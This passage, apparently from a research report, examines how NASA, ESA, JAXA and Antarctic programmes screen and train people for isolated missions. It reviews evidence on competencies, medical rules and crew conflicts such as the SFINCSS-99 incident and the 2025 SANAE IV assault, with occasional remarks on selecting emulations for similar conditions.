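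Finally, they sent 28 experts a survey, and 15 replied. The experts scored each competency from 0 to 100 for its importance on each mission, and said whether a recruit must already have it or could learn it on the job. This last judgement determines what an agency must select for, because it can recruit somebody who is only adequate at a skill if people can learn that skill in training. *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation, Coordination* (Landon, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022), NASA's review of the evidence on crews as teams, reports that the experts most wanted sociability, adaptability, motivation, communication and teamwork in new recruits. It also gives the average scores, some of which are below.

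| Competency | Space station, up to 6 months | Deep space, 12 to 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 82 (1st of 18) | 92 (6th) |
| Communication | 79 (2nd) | 89 (9th) |
| Self-care | 79 (4th) | 95 (1st) |
| Following others when the situation calls for it | 79 (6th) | 83 (15th) |
| Technical skill | 76 (7th) | 94 (2nd) |
| Small group living | 71 (13th) | 94 (3rd) |
| Working autonomously | 69 (15th) | 90 (8th) |
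| Emotional independence | 60 (18th) | 86 (11th) |

Emotional independence gains the most points, followed by small group living. Mission length may not be the main reason for these gains, since going from six months on the station to twelve changed most scores only slightly. The largest jump, about ten points, came with a smaller vehicle and a delay of minutes in talking to Earth. The smaller vehicle, smaller crew, greater distance and delay appeared together in the mission descriptions, so we cannot tell from the scores which of them worried the experts.

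Of the conditions a Mars crew would face, an emulation would share the communication delay. If it ran 100 times faster than a human, and someone outside took ten seconds to answer, it would wait nearly 17 minutes, about as long as a message takes to reach a distant Mars crew in the job analysis.

Once the experts have described the behaviour, NASA can design an exercise to show whether a finalist behaves that way. To assess small group living, for example, observers might note whether the finalist puts shared equipment back without a reminder. But the method is limited by what the experts believe. None of them had been on a deep-space mission, and all the astronauts among them had passed NASA's selection. They could easily underrate a quality that every colleague had, because they had never seen a crew work without it.

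### What the agencies keep secret

Outsiders can learn which broad competencies the agencies look for, but not much about how they score them. NASA withholds its test battery and the detailed components of each competency so that applicants can't prepare the right answers. ESA kept its tasks confidential, and Oubaid compares the ideal mixture of qualities to the recipe for a special sauce. JAXA will not tell applicants why they failed, and it kept reporters out of the final exam.

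This is reasonable during a selection round, but it makes the methods hard to check afterwards. Landon and colleagues note that the agencies have not released objective performance data on enough astronauts to analyse, so researchers cannot work out which criteria are best. JAXA also promises that once the round is over it will destroy the personal information of everyone it does not hire, although it may compile statistics from it first. That protects the applicants, but later researchers could not find out what became of the people JAXA turned down.

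JAXA is more open with applicants about what they are agreeing to. It explains the tests before each stage and does not test anyone who does not consent. It also tells those who advance about the risks of training and flight, and that they may never fly. An emulation project would have more reason than a space agency to ask for consent in steps, since volunteers may not understand what they are volunteering for until late in the process.

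### Putting a crew together

NASA, ESA and JAXA recruit astronauts individually and form crews from them later, sometimes many years later. NASA's *Risk of In-Mission Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation*, a summary updated in 2025, says that astronaut selection successfully assesses each person's team skills but that "crew composition is not data-driven".

NASA could use research by Landon and colleagues, who report that differences in personality and values affect team performance more strongly, and for longer, than differences in age, gender or nationality. They pay particular attention to faultlines, places where a group might split because several differences coincide. In a crew of two American pilots and two Japanese doctors, for example, nationality, language and profession all divide the group in the same place. A crew with a pilot and a doctor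 from each country is just as diverse, but each person has something in common with more of the others.

Choosing similar people does not remove the problem. A preliminary analysis of Apollo transcripts found faultlines even in crews of three white American men, all engineers, who came from regions with different attitudes to rules and honour. Small differences can also grow over time. One space station astronaut wrote about losing patience with a crewmate without being able to explain what was so annoying. Landon and colleagues recommend avoiding strong faultlines and crews with only one member of a group, such as a single American among Russians.

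Pena and Chen recently simulated Mars crews and found that crews with a mixture of personalities did better than crews in which everyone was the same, according to Scimex's *Who should we send to Mars?*. This seems discouraging for a team made of copies of one emulation, but the simulation only shows what follows from the rules its designers gave it. The simulated people also never changed, a limitation that Dinner mentions in *Not all alphas* and that would matter on a mission of several years.

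Most research on team composition comes from ordinary workplaces or simulated missions on Earth. Landon and colleagues say that no reliable data exist to measure how team-level factors such as composition affect results in space. NASA therefore could not calculate the best crew even if it could choose freely.

A crew needs the right mix of technical skills, and its members have to fit the equipment. According to JAXA's guide, the Russian Soyuz capsule takes only people who weigh between 50 and 95 kilograms, and spacesuit sizes can restrict who goes on a mission. Governments assign some places by nationality. For instance, Japan and the United States agreed to work towards landing a Japanese astronaut on the Moon by the end of the decade, as reported in *Surgeon, scientist named Japan's first new astronauts in 13 years* (2023). If a seat must go to a JAXA astronaut and JAXA has only a handful,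 there is little room to choose someone whose personality suits the rest of the crew.

Training schedules can also keep future crewmates apart, so they do not know one another well at launch. Professional crews on the space station sometimes host private astronauts, who have not been selected or trained to the same standard. NASA specialists told Landon and colleagues that these visitors add to the crew's workload and stress, though one astronaut saw a benefit in watching someone experience spaceflight for the first time.

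### Years of training and observation

People who pass selection still need long training before they fly. NASA's new recruits train for nearly two years before they can receive a flight assignment. ESA's basic training lasts one year and includes practising spacewalks underwater, according to *Astronaut basic training spacewalk simulation for Sophie* (2024). JAXA warns that training before a first flight can last seven to ten years. Makoto Suwa, one of its two recent recruits, joined in 2023 and qualified as an astronaut in October 2024. JAXA's *SUWA Makoto* lists his first stay on the space station for about 2027.

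NASA's recruits fly jets, practise survival skills and emergency procedures, and learn Russian and the station's systems. They also learn to live in a group through outdoor leadership courses in the wilderness, and some astronauts stay in an undersea habitat. NASA's course in expeditionary skills teaches them to lead, follow, communicate, and look after themselves and their team. In *Training the 8-Balls* (2014), Barrett, Holland and Sipes argue that even people selected for "the right stuff" need psychological training, partly because it improves performance and safety as well as helping people adapt.

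Few studies have tested this training on astronauts, and most of the good evidence that it works comes from other groups. When NASA's flight controllers began holding structured discussions of their teamwork after each simulation, they qualified in half the time. Across many kinds of team, such discussions improve performance by 20 to 25%. But team skills can fade within six to twelve months of training, which is as long as many missions.

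Training also serves as a second selection because it gives the agency years to watch people. JAXA evaluates its candidates before certifying them as astronauts, and some may never fly because of that evaluation or changes in its programmes. In NASA data from the shuttle years, astronauts who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, waited longer for their first flight. Landon and colleagues infer that coworkers saw calmer people as better choices for a mission. The people who reach orbit have therefore passed a judgement based on years of working with them, which a test at recruitment can't provide.

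### Help during the mission

Each astronaut on the station has an assigned psychologist, who holds private conferences with them and can help at once if, say, a parent dies during the mission. The conferences are confidential, and nobody records them for research. Before launch, families get help with practical matters such as wills and emergency contacts. During the mission, astronauts can phone home, and one wrote in a journal of doing so every day.

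The journals also show that crew members had conflicts in every part of their missions, more often in the second half. Support from the ground can ease that friction, sometimes unintentionally. Studies of crews on Mir and the space station suggest that people took out their bad moods on mission control, perhaps to stay on good terms with the crewmates they had to live with.

If all this fails, the crew can go home early, as one crew did in January 2026. The option to leave limits how long a serious problem can last, and knowing they have it may make the confinement easier for the crew to bear.

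With this much training and support, nobody can credit selection alone when a crew behaves well, though DLR's article treats the faultless missions of ESA's 2008 class as confirmation that its psychologists choose well. To measure selection's contribution, an agency would need to give the same training and support to people it had rejected, then send them to space too. Private astronauts don't provide a clean comparison because they have had both less selection and less training, so any difference in their behaviour could come from either.

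At NASA, the same group of specialists screens applicants, trains astronauts, supports them in flight and helps their families, according to *NASA Astronaut Selection 2009* (Holland, Sipes and colleagues, 2011). So a psychologist who notices a weakness at selection may be able to help the astronaut manage it years later. That help is good for the astronaut, but it would also hide the weakness from anyone checking whether selection scores predict trouble.

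The support would be weaker on the way to Mars, where communication delays rule out live conversation with psychologists or family. When researchers imposed a delay of only 50 seconds each way on space station crews, tasks took longer, stress and frustration rose, and well-being fell. In the same study, greater autonomy was associated with better performance and well-being, but it did not explain the effects of the delay. As of 2022, nobody had studied a crew in space that had to run its own affairs for a long period.

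## How do Antarctic programmes select people for the winter?

Antarctic programmes have to fill many more places than space agencies do, every year and from a much smaller pool of applicants. Australia recruits 180 to 200 support staff a year, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *Life in the Australian Antarctic Program*. *Psychological selection of Antarctic personnel* (Grant, Eriksen and colleagues, 2007) reports tests of 348 applicants to the British Antarctic Survey, which accepted 177 of them. NASA accepted about one applicant in 800 for its 2025 class.

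Some jobs attract fewer applicants than others. In 1966 the US Navy had 42 hospital corpsmen (medics) applying for three posts at its small Antarctic stations, but only 20 cooks applying for four, according to *Selection for Antarctic Service* (Gunderson, 1966). The surplus of medics did not help fill the cooks' posts.

About 20 people winter at each Australian station, according to ACRRM (2024), an Australian college for rural doctors. Most are there to keep the station running: a leader, a chef, a doctor, communications staff and tradespeople. A station often has only one electrician or plumber, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Antarctic Selection*, so if that person stops working, nobody else is fully qualified to take over.

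Each job has its own strains. Gunderson, who studied winterers for the Navy, wrote that the cook worked in the room where everyone gathered and heard everyone's opinions of the food. Radio operators at the South Pole worked alternate 24-hour shifts in winter, often away from the others. The medic had few patients, did odd jobs and felt less useful as the year went on. A sociable person who hated being alone might therefore thrive as a cook but be miserable as a radio operator at the same station.

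Winterers also get much less training than astronauts. Australians train for two to ten weeks before they leave, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *General information*, while NASA's recruits train for nearly two years. This gives the Australian programme little time to notice a bad choice, but it already knows some people from earlier seasons. Nash, in *Who should work in Antarctica?* (2022), reports that Australia has historically relied on at least 40% of its expeditioners returning for another season.

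A selection mistake is hard to correct once winter begins. NSF's *Physical Qualification (PQ) Guidelines* (2025) warn that a winter evacuation is risky, may take days or weeks, and may be impossible. In the 1960s, the Navy asked the psychiatrists and psychologists who screened its volunteers to compare the stress of a winter at a small station with that of eleven other assignments. The psychologists thought only astronaut training was more stressful, while the psychiatrists thought underground intelligence work was too.

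### From expedition leaders to Navy psychiatrists

On the early expeditions, leaders chose their own men. Robert Falcon Scott valued youth and varied experience, Ernest Shackleton relied on his friends' recommendations, and Douglas Mawson preferred older men of sound morals. Many governments built permanent stations around the time of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort in 1957 and 1958, and then needed another method to choose staff.

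The US Navy, which built and maintained the American stations, began assessing winterers psychiatrically in about 1957. *Navy Psychiatric Assessment Program in the Antarctic*, published in 1962, reviews the first five years. There were no documented cases of psychosis. Six men went on the sick list for psychiatric reasons, and only one of them, who had a personality disorder, had been through the assessment. The paper concludes that the programme effectively kept out people who would become seriously ill.

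Five of the six cases were men who had skipped the assessment, but whether that is striking depends on how many winterers skipped it overall. It would be striking if one man in ten had, and no more than we would expect by chance if five in six had.

The assessors changed their criteria during those five years. By 1962 they thought a man's adjustment would depend most on how well he did his job, and next on the make-up of his group. Extreme rigidity was the only neurotic trait they thought disqualifying by itself. So the Navy, whose crews spent months in isolation from the start, was considering more than illness within a few years, much sooner than NASA.

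### Gunderson's three criteria

In 1962 the Navy began a larger research programme to develop selection criteria, according to *A Review of Psychological Studies in the U. S. Antarctic Programme* (1988). To find out which volunteers would do well, the researchers first had to decide what doing well meant. Gunderson and his colleagues settled on three components:

- **Task ability**: how motivated a person is to do the job, and how well they do it. Gunderson's 1966 report calls this task motivation.
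- **Emotional stability**: whether the person stays on an even keel, with few swings of mood.
- **Social compatibility**: how well the person gets on with others, especially in a small group.

Someone can do well on one and badly on another. A mechanic might keep every generator running and still be so unpleasant at meals that people avoid the mess hall.

Station leaders and the other winterers rated each man during the winter. Supervisors could see whether he did his work, and his companions also saw him off duty. Gunderson's team also collected ratings of leadership and overall effectiveness, and asked the men who their friends were. Cooks named the most friends and were named most often, while radio and electronics technicians were lowest on both counts. The ratings may therefore reflect a man's job as well as the man himself, since everybody visits the kitchen and few people visit the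 radio room.

By 1966, a Navy volunteer needed a recommendation from his commanding officer and a record free of debt and domestic problems to be considered. He then filled in questionnaires on his history, values and personality. A psychologist interviewed him about how he had coped with his family, school, marriage and military service, and a psychiatrist asked about his present state of mind and his reasons for going. A young man whose pregnant wife depended heavily on him would have had to explain why he wanted to go. The two examiners wrote separate evaluations before agreeing on a joint rating.

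They had two aims. The first, which corresponds to select-out, was to disqualify the few men with serious disorders. The second, which corresponds to select-in, was to rank the rest within each trade, so that radio operators competed with other radio operators. Gunderson admitted that ranking was difficult and that a short interview could only partly achieve it.

He thought it obvious that men with paranoid symptoms, severe anxiety, open hostility or "homosexual tendencies" should not go. He offered no evidence for the last exclusion, which was a prejudice of the time. People who are excluded cannot show that the rule against them is wrong, so an emulation project with a similar list of disqualifying traits could keep a bad rule for a long time.

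Men who liked many hobbies tended to get lower ratings for emotional stability at the small stations, with a correlation of −0.22. At McMurdo, where about 250 people wintered and there was more to do, men with many activities got better ratings. Those who said they were most eager to go tended to do slightly worse. Gunderson thought they expected too much and were disappointed, and he considered scepticism, even slight pessimism, more suitable. These correlations are weak, and he tried so many questions that some would have reached this size by chance. But the result for hobbies is a reason not to assume that a trait that helps at one station will help at another.

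### Current practice

The American, British and Australian programmes all require medical clearance, but they differ over how much psychology to add to it.

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological assessment | Review of mental health records; a separate behavioural assessment for winter at the South Pole | None beyond the medical screening | Personality questionnaire and interview with a psychologist, for stays of three months or more |
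| Group assessment | Team building for South Pole winterers | – | Up to 24 hours at an assessment centre |
| Who decides on medical fitness | University of Texas Medical Branch in most cases; the National Science Foundation (NSF) on appeal | Medical director of the British Antarctic Survey Medical Unit | Polar Medicine Unit |

The United States has cut back its psychological testing. The federal regulation *45 C.F.R. Part 675* calls for designated physicians and clinical psychologists to evaluate people who intend to winter. In 2009, everyone wintering at McMurdo or the South Pole needed a psychological screening, according to *Medical and Dental*, an instruction guide from RPSC, the contractor that then ran the stations.

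The NSF replaced those assessments with three other measures (NSF, 2024). A medical contractor reviews everyone's mental health information and refers some people to a specialist. Candidates for the South Pole winter attend team-building exercises together if they can. The company that hires the staff must also record any worrying behaviour it notices during hiring or team building, and discuss the outcomes after the season. When someone already in Antarctica for the summer asks to stay for the winter at the Pole, the company must consult their supervisor and review their performance evaluations.

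NSF publishes its medical criteria. Under the 2025 guidelines, any of the following makes a person "not physically qualified" for the winter:

- psychosis, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, suicidal thoughts or an emergency visit for a psychiatric condition within the past ten years;
- a change of psychiatric medication within the past year;
- current psychiatric treatment without a supporting letter from whoever provides it;
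- bipolar disorder;
- seasonal affective disorder that is severe or does not respond to light therapy;
- attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that needs medication, because the supply is unreliable in winter.

Anyone who fails can ask for a waiver. People who are stable in treatment may still go, but for a winter post their clinician has to support sending them somewhere with "essentially no medevac capability".

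Britain does the least psychological testing. Nash reports that the British Antarctic Survey uses no psychological evaluations and relies on interviews, a medical assessment and the judgement of experienced Antarctic staff. Even when Grant and colleagues gave its applicants nine psychological tests, the selection panel did not see the scores. The British Antarctic Survey Medical Unit (2025) asks staff for a health self-assessment and a dental check every year, and for a doctor's examination every five years until they are 35, every three until they are 50, and annually after that. The same system selects the four people who spend the winter on Bird Island, off South Georgia, where they would find it hard to avoid one another.

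Australia does more, and the process can take eight months. Technical experts first check that applicants can do the job, and doctors review their medical histories. Most of those who remain then attend an assessment centre, where panels watch them in group discussions and activities during a 24-hour stay. There is also an eight-hour online version, and some people have a behavioural interview instead. When Nash did her research, the assessors looked for a strong work ethic, a positive contribution to the community (including responsible drinking), respect for authority and willingness to share chores. Nash wrote that scientists and doctors did not go through this process. By July 2026, however, the Australian Antarctic Division (2026) required people it did not employ to have their personal qualities assessed for stays of more than two weeks, and to see a psychologist for stays of three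 months or more.

The overnight stay lets assessors see how people behave after the formal exercises end. It is much shorter than the week JAXA's finalists once spent in an isolation chamber, but Australia fills dozens of jobs each year and could hardly isolate every candidate for a week.

South Africa also uses tests. Appointment to its next team on sub-Antarctic Marion Island is subject to security vetting, a medical examination and a psychometric assessment, according to SANAP's *Marion Island 2027–2028 Overwintering Team* notice.

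### How much screening is worthwhile?

The main argument for thorough screening is that a breakdown in winter could be disastrous. Monash Lens' *The toughest workplace in the world* (2017) quotes the warning that "if you get the team wrong, people could die." The station has one doctor and a small clinic, and colleagues might have to watch over someone in crisis for weeks while doing that person's job.

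Some evidence suggests that a person's medical history is worth checking. World Extreme Medicine's *Mental Health on Expeditions* cites a study in which doctors recorded illness and injury on 232 expeditions between 2004 and 2008. They reported 16 psychiatric incidents, and in 13 of them an already diagnosed depressive illness got worse. Asking about past depression could therefore have identified most of the people who had trouble. But the figures do not show how many others with a history of depression went on those expeditions and were fine. If there were hundreds, a rule against past depression would have excluded them all to prevent 13 incidents.

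The same problem arises with any imperfect test for something rare. Suppose that three out of 100 volunteers would break down, and that a test identifies two of them but also flags ten of the other 97. A programme using it would reject twelve people to prevent two breakdowns. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, partly because descriptions of psychiatric evacuations from polar stations are very rare, as *Markers of Distress Among Antarctic Evacuees* points out. The personality tests that programmes have tried may be less accurate than the test in this example, and a later section examines how well they predict.

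A programme with fourteen medics for every post can easily reject twelve of them. If it has only two plumbers for one post, it may have to choose between one who failed the test and one who is not very good at the job. Philip Law, who directed Australia's expeditions from 1947 to 1966, said that he sometimes had to accept weaker candidates to keep the programme going. The Navy had about 1,500 applicants for its 1965 expedition, but numbers then fell and it struggled to fill every position. Such shortages are not universal. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (1986) had a comparison group of 2,396 enlisted men whom the Navy had accepted for winter duty but who never wintered.

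Strict rules also give people a reason to hide their problems. E&E News interviewed a researcher with well-controlled anxiety and mild depression whose psychiatrist had approved her for fieldwork. She failed the American screening because she had adjusted her medication within the past year. She won an appeal, with restrictions, but said she would be extremely unwilling to change her medication in future unless it was critical. The 2025 guidelines still contain the one-year rule, which is meant to identify people whose condition is unstable. Someone with the same symptoms who never sees a doctor would pass. NASA's astronauts had a similar incentive to hide problems in 2007.

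The U.S. Antarctic Program warns applicants that withholding information may disqualify them permanently. The warning can deter only people who expect to be caught, and it may discourage those who have already concealed something from asking for help in Antarctica. Volunteers for emulation might also conceal a past illness if they thought it would rule them out. A project that wanted honest answers would have to let people admit to past depression and still be chosen.

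Privacy is also a difficulty. NSF requires the clinic at a participant's station to have a copy of their medical record. This is sensible because the doctor there may have to treat them without outside help, but in a party of 20 or 40, they also eat with that doctor every day. Another researcher told E&E News that a ship's doctor had questioned her about her mental health after she became withdrawn, and that she had mentioned seeing a therapist. Although her therapist confirmed that she had no diagnosis, the programme barred her from the next season for anxiety and other conditions. Twenty-five professors and senior scientists have asked NSF for a fairer and more transparent process. NSF says that 28% of the people it screened before one pandemic season failed, but this figure covers all medical reasons, and NSF had added requirements because of Covid-19.

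Group assessments avoid some of these problems because they depend on how people behave rather than on what they disclose, but they can favour people who resemble those already there. Assessors have good reason to look for people who will fit in. One of Nash's interviewees said that most of the job can be taught, but "it's really hard to teach someone how not to be a dickhead." However, some of the women Nash interviewed described stations as "blokey" or predatory, and women made up only 24% of Australian expeditioners, compared with 33% of Americans. At a station like that, a woman who objects to harassment might seem to fit in badly when the problem is the men harassing her. Nash interviewed 17 people who had been to Antarctica and volunteered for the study, so her interviews can show that this happens but not how often it affects who gets hired.

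Checking medical histories is easier to justify than personality testing, because a recent psychosis is a specific danger that a small clinic could not manage. But a programme could judge how stable someone is now without penalising them for having changed their treatment. Programmes could also collect data on much of what is still disputed. NSF now requires its contractors to report how many people they refer for mental health evaluation and how many waivers they grant or refuse, with reasons. If it also tracked how people with waivers fared over the winter, it could find out whether they had more trouble than everyone else.

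## What has gone wrong among people who passed selection?

Most of the people in the best-known conflicts in space, in simulators and at polar stations had passed some kind of screening. One of them attacked his team leader less than four weeks after his ship sailed. Others came home from space early for reasons that are still disputed.

The evidence from space is poor, and accounts of long Russian flights are largely anecdotal. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, list low energy, mood changes, bad relations, faulty decisions and memory lapses among the problems on past missions. None had led to a disaster. Astronauts often avoid showing open aggression, according to *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, published in July 2026. That is probably good for the crew, but it means that people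 on the ground may not notice a bad relationship for months.

### Two early returns from orbit

In July 1976 Boris Volynov and Vitaly Zholobov flew on Soyuz 21 to the Salyut 5 space station for a military reconnaissance mission of about two months. They landed after 49 days, in what RussianSpaceWeb calls "rather strange circumstances". Volynov was one of the first twenty cosmonauts, so he had passed the Soviet Union's original medical screening.

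Spacefacts' *Human Orbital Spaceflights*, an online record of crewed missions, says the crew came back because Zholobov was in poor condition, with space sickness and psychological problems. It says the cause may have been nitric acid fumes leaking from the station's propellant tanks, or the two men skipping exercise and sleeping too little. Flight International later reported that Russia had rejected the story of an acrid smell and attributed the evacuation to the men's "psychological incompatibility".

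The admission that the cosmonauts could not get on deserves to be taken seriously, because a government has little to gain from making it. But more than one of these explanations could be true. Two men who were short of sleep, unwell and worried about the air would probably have quarrelled, and someone could later have called them incompatible. Working out which trouble came first would require the medical records and the crew's conversations with the ground.

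If fumes were to blame, no psychological test would have helped. If the men were incompatible, examining each more thoroughly might not have helped either, because each could have been suitable with a different partner. The selectors would have had to observe the two together, ideally for weeks.

The second case looks more like an ordinary illness. Vladimir Vasyutin, the 33-year-old commander of Soyuz T-14, left the Salyut 7 station with his two crewmates in November 1985, after 65 days in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Abort Space Mission; Commander Ill* cited the official press agency, Tass, as saying that he was sick and needed hospital treatment. The newspaper called this the first mission cut short by a crew member's illness. If Zholobov's condition ended Soyuz 21, Vasyutin's mission was at least the second, and the mistake suggests how little outsiders knew about the earlier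 flight.

Viktor Savinykh, a crewmate, published parts of his diary in *Pravda* the following month. He wrote that Vasyutin stopped eating and sleeping properly and became "a bundle of nerves", and that the others tried to help with jokes and advice before "pain appeared", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). Without the pain, these symptoms could suggest a breakdown, and Spacefacts mentions unnamed sources who blamed an incapacitating psychological condition.

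The medical explanation has much better support. Spacefacts describes a severe urinary tract infection with a high fever, which took nearly six weeks of antibiotics to clear, and Smithsonian Magazine calls the illness a prostate infection. An infection could also explain Vasyutin's lost sleep and appetite, as could fear if he knew that reporting his symptoms would end the mission.

Vasyutin may have known about the problem before launch. Windows to the Universe's *Vladimir Vasyutin*, a short biography on an educational site, says he hid an inflamed prostate from the doctors. This is a weak source for a serious accusation. If it is true, the screening failed because it relied on him to report a condition that could lose him his flight, a consequence of honesty that NASA's astronauts also feared in 2007. A longer list of disqualifying conditions would not have helped, because he could have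 hidden those too.

Because they returned early, the crew left major experiments unfinished and did not carry out tests meant for the next station, Mir. Engineers considered delaying Mir's launch so that another crew could finish the work. They decided against it, and Mir's first crew flew across to Salyut 7 for several weeks instead.

Later writers do not always keep the two cases apart. *Web-Based, Interactive, Interest-Based Negotiation Training for Managing Conflict in Isolated Environments* lists both among three Soviet missions that people have said were cut short by interpersonal conflict. The list is correct about what people have said, but a reader who saw only the list would conclude that a quarrel ended Soyuz T-14 early, although the commander's illness is enough to explain it.

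### Lebedev's diary

Anatoly Berezovoy and Valentin Lebedev stayed on Salyut 7 for 211 days in 1982, longer than anyone had spent in space before, and landed without an emergency. The evidence of strain comes from the diary Lebedev later published, which appeared in English as *Diary of a Cosmonaut*. About two months into the flight, with five months left, he wrote that they were passing each other in silence, feeling offended, and that they had to find some way to improve things.

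Lebedev's diary, written at the time, is good evidence of how he felt but much weaker evidence of how Berezovoy felt or which of them was harder to live with. *Psykologi i verdensrommet* (2005), a Norwegian article on psychology in space, explains that beliefs about the subject used to rest mainly on diaries and on books by astronauts and cosmonauts, but that most of the knowledge now comes from crews in comparable conditions on Earth.

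The selectors may not have made a mistake with this pair. A rule strict enough to keep the two apart might have prevented months of unhappiness, but it would have broken up a crew that finished a record-breaking mission. Anyone judging a selection method has to decide whether such a flight counts as a success, and a space agency that looked only at the work done would count it as one. The question is harder to avoid with an emulation, which might have to endure for decades the silent resentment that a person can bear for seven months.

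### The New Year's party in the Moscow simulator

SFINCSS-99 was a 264-day simulation of a space station, held in sealed chambers in Moscow. Four Russians lived there for 240 days. Two international crews of four joined them, one after the other, for 110 days each, according to Kass and Kass (2025), in *Gleaning from Diaries in Long-Duration Isolation*.

It began well. After two months, the Russian institute in charge sent out a progress report, which Morphew (1999) reproduced in *IBPP Research Associates*. The crews had completed 98% of the planned work, their health was good, and they were getting on well with one another and with mission control. The one slight disappointment was that the two crews talked to each other less than the organisers had expected.

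The second international crew arrived in December. It consisted of a Russian, an Austrian, a Japanese man and Judith Lapierre, a 32-year-old Canadian who was the only woman among the eight people inside. By New Year's Eve her crew had been there about four weeks and the other crew, four Russians, six months. Everyone drank vodka at the party, and two of the Russians got into a violent fight. Later the Russian commander pulled Lapierre out of range of the observation cameras and kissed her.

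The organisers and Lapierre agreed on much of what happened. The Washington Times (2000) quotes Vadim Gushin, the psychologist in charge, as saying that no one denied the kiss. The project's controllers said that Russians draw no real distinction between a kiss on the cheek and one on the lips at a celebration. The Washington Times also reports that the men who fought had settled their differences within minutes. Lapierre said that she had refused, that the man had used his tongue, and that it was an act of aggression. She also described a fist fight that left blood on the walls, according to The Moscow Times' *Mock Mission to Mars Models Landing on Red Planet* (2011).

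Gushin thought the real question was how much importance each side attached to the kiss, which leaves out Lapierre's refusal. A custom of kissing at parties could explain why a man expected a kiss to be welcome, but not why he first moved her away from the cameras or why he went on after she said no. The supervisors admitted that they had been insensitive and should have supported her more, but they also argued that she should have been more tolerant and studied Russian culture. Lapierre had not expected politeness. She said she could put up with the girlie posters and the men looking at pornography, and objected only to the use of force.

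Two of the four long-stay Russians belonged to the country's cosmonaut team, so they had passed one of the most demanding selections in the world. The published accounts do not identify either of them as one of the men who fought. The organisers had picked Lapierre's own crew to maximise the potential for conflict and cultural misunderstanding, so the simulation was not a fair test of whether careful selection can prevent conflict. They also made her the only woman in the group, the kind of arrangement Landon and colleagues advise against.

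A different crew might have avoided the incident, but the same crew might also have avoided it with less vodka, a rule about physical contact that everyone had agreed to beforehand, or a supervisor who took the complaint seriously the next morning. These three changes would have been easier to put in place than a better personality test, and none would have required predicting which man would misbehave.

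A much simpler group also had difficulties in an earlier simulation at the same replica of Mir. Sandal (2001), in *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation*, followed three people through 135 days of confinement, using questionnaires, interviews, ratings by crewmates and analysis of their communication. The crew competed over leadership at the beginning, and cohesion declined later. Two earlier studies for the European Space Agency had found that tension rose at the start, around the middle and near the end, so an organiser who had read them would have had some reason to expect trouble even without a party.

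Kass and Kass used the diaries of the SFINCSS crews to study their interactions. The crew members said that journals and interviews after the mission let them express themselves better than the structured questionnaires did. If a questionnaire asked someone to rate the crew's cohesion from one to seven, a four could mean a dull week or a frightening one. Someone keeping a diary would record which it was, provided they trusted whoever was going to read it.

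### Assaults at Antarctic stations

In October 2018 a man at Russia's Bellingshausen station stabbed a colleague, an attack that Al Jazeera's *South Africa’s Antarctica base hit by assault claims* mentions in covering a later case. The victim survived, and a St Petersburg court closed the criminal case the following year after the two men reconciled. Newspapers around the world repeated a story, with no named source, that the victim had provoked the attack by repeatedly giving away the endings of books. Press coverage focused far more on the motive than on how either man had been screened, so the case is of little use for judging selection.

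In an even more popular story, a Soviet scientist at Vostok station kills a colleague with an axe after losing a game of chess. The story has no known primary source and is best treated as a legend.

The best-documented case is South African. On 1 February 2025 a team of nine set out for SANAE IV, a base on a cliff more than 4,000 kilometres from South Africa, to stay for about 13 months. On 27 February someone reported that a member of the team had assaulted its leader.

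DFFE, the department responsible for the base, described the team's selection in *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica*. It had assessed every candidate's technical skills, psychology, medical history and past relationships with other people. Everyone considered for an interview had an independent psychometric assessment, which was meant to show whether they could cope with isolation and live with others in a confined space. The chosen team then trained together before leaving, and neither the assessments nor the training raised any concern.

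The public learned of the assault in March, when a newspaper obtained an email from a member of the team. According to ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats*, the writer, who was afraid of becoming "the next victim", said that the man had attacked the leader and made threats. The newspaper also reported an alleged death threat.

The environment minister, Dion George, confirmed the assault. He said an argument between the man and the leader had escalated, and compared the conditions to cabin fever, according to Report Focus News (2025). Al Jazeera reports that the argument was over a schedule change. The man wrote a formal apology, had further psychological evaluation and, officials said, showed remorse. The department opened a disciplinary process over the assault and an investigation into allegations of sexual harassment, but said reports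 of a sexual assault were wrong. The disciplinary process was still going on in late March, according to Modise (2025).

The assault and the apology are well established, but the threats and the harassment were still allegations when the inquiries opened. The inquiries' results do not seem to be public. SANAP reports that the relief team sailed on 24 December 2025, ten months after the assault.

The most important unresolved question for selection is whether people raised concerns about the man while the supply ship could still have taken him home. The Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025) reports the email author's claim that they did. The department said that no incident had required anyone to return, and that it would have replaced the person at once if one had. Both statements could be true if the team was uneasy about him but could not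 point to a specific incident. In that case, his colleagues noticed within days something the tests had missed, and nobody with the power to act did so in time.

Supercluster, a publication about space, argues that the case shows shortcomings in psychological screening. It does show that the screening was imperfect, which nobody disputes, but to call the test a bad one we would need to know how many people it had correctly rejected and how many of the teams it approved had spent the winter peacefully. The case is stronger evidence for a smaller change, such as keeping the ship within reach for a few weeks and asking each team member in private whether anyone should leave on it.

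Early trouble is worth acting on. As the department remarked, people often need time to adjust when they arrive, but bad relationships that form early in isolation tend to stay bad, according to research reviewed in *Living on the edge* (Van Puyvelde, Gijbels and colleagues, 2022). *Living on the edge* also describes a study in which conflict with a crewmate predicted more strain the next day, and strain predicted more conflict, especially when people had a lot of work. In a winter team, that cycle can repeat for months.

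South African officials had seen a similar case before. In 2017 a member of the team on Marion Island smashed up a colleague's room with an axe, over what a report to Parliament described as an apparent love triangle. Legislators thought the researchers were living under great stress. A psychologist in Cape Town could not have assessed the love triangle before the team left unless it had already formed.

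### Harassment in the Antarctic programmes

Most misconduct at polar stations never reaches a parliament or a newspaper. In a report NSF published in 2022, 59% of the women in the US Antarctic Program, which medically screens everyone it sends, said they had experienced harassment or assault in Antarctica. This suggests that misconduct is much more common than the handful of notorious incidents would indicate.

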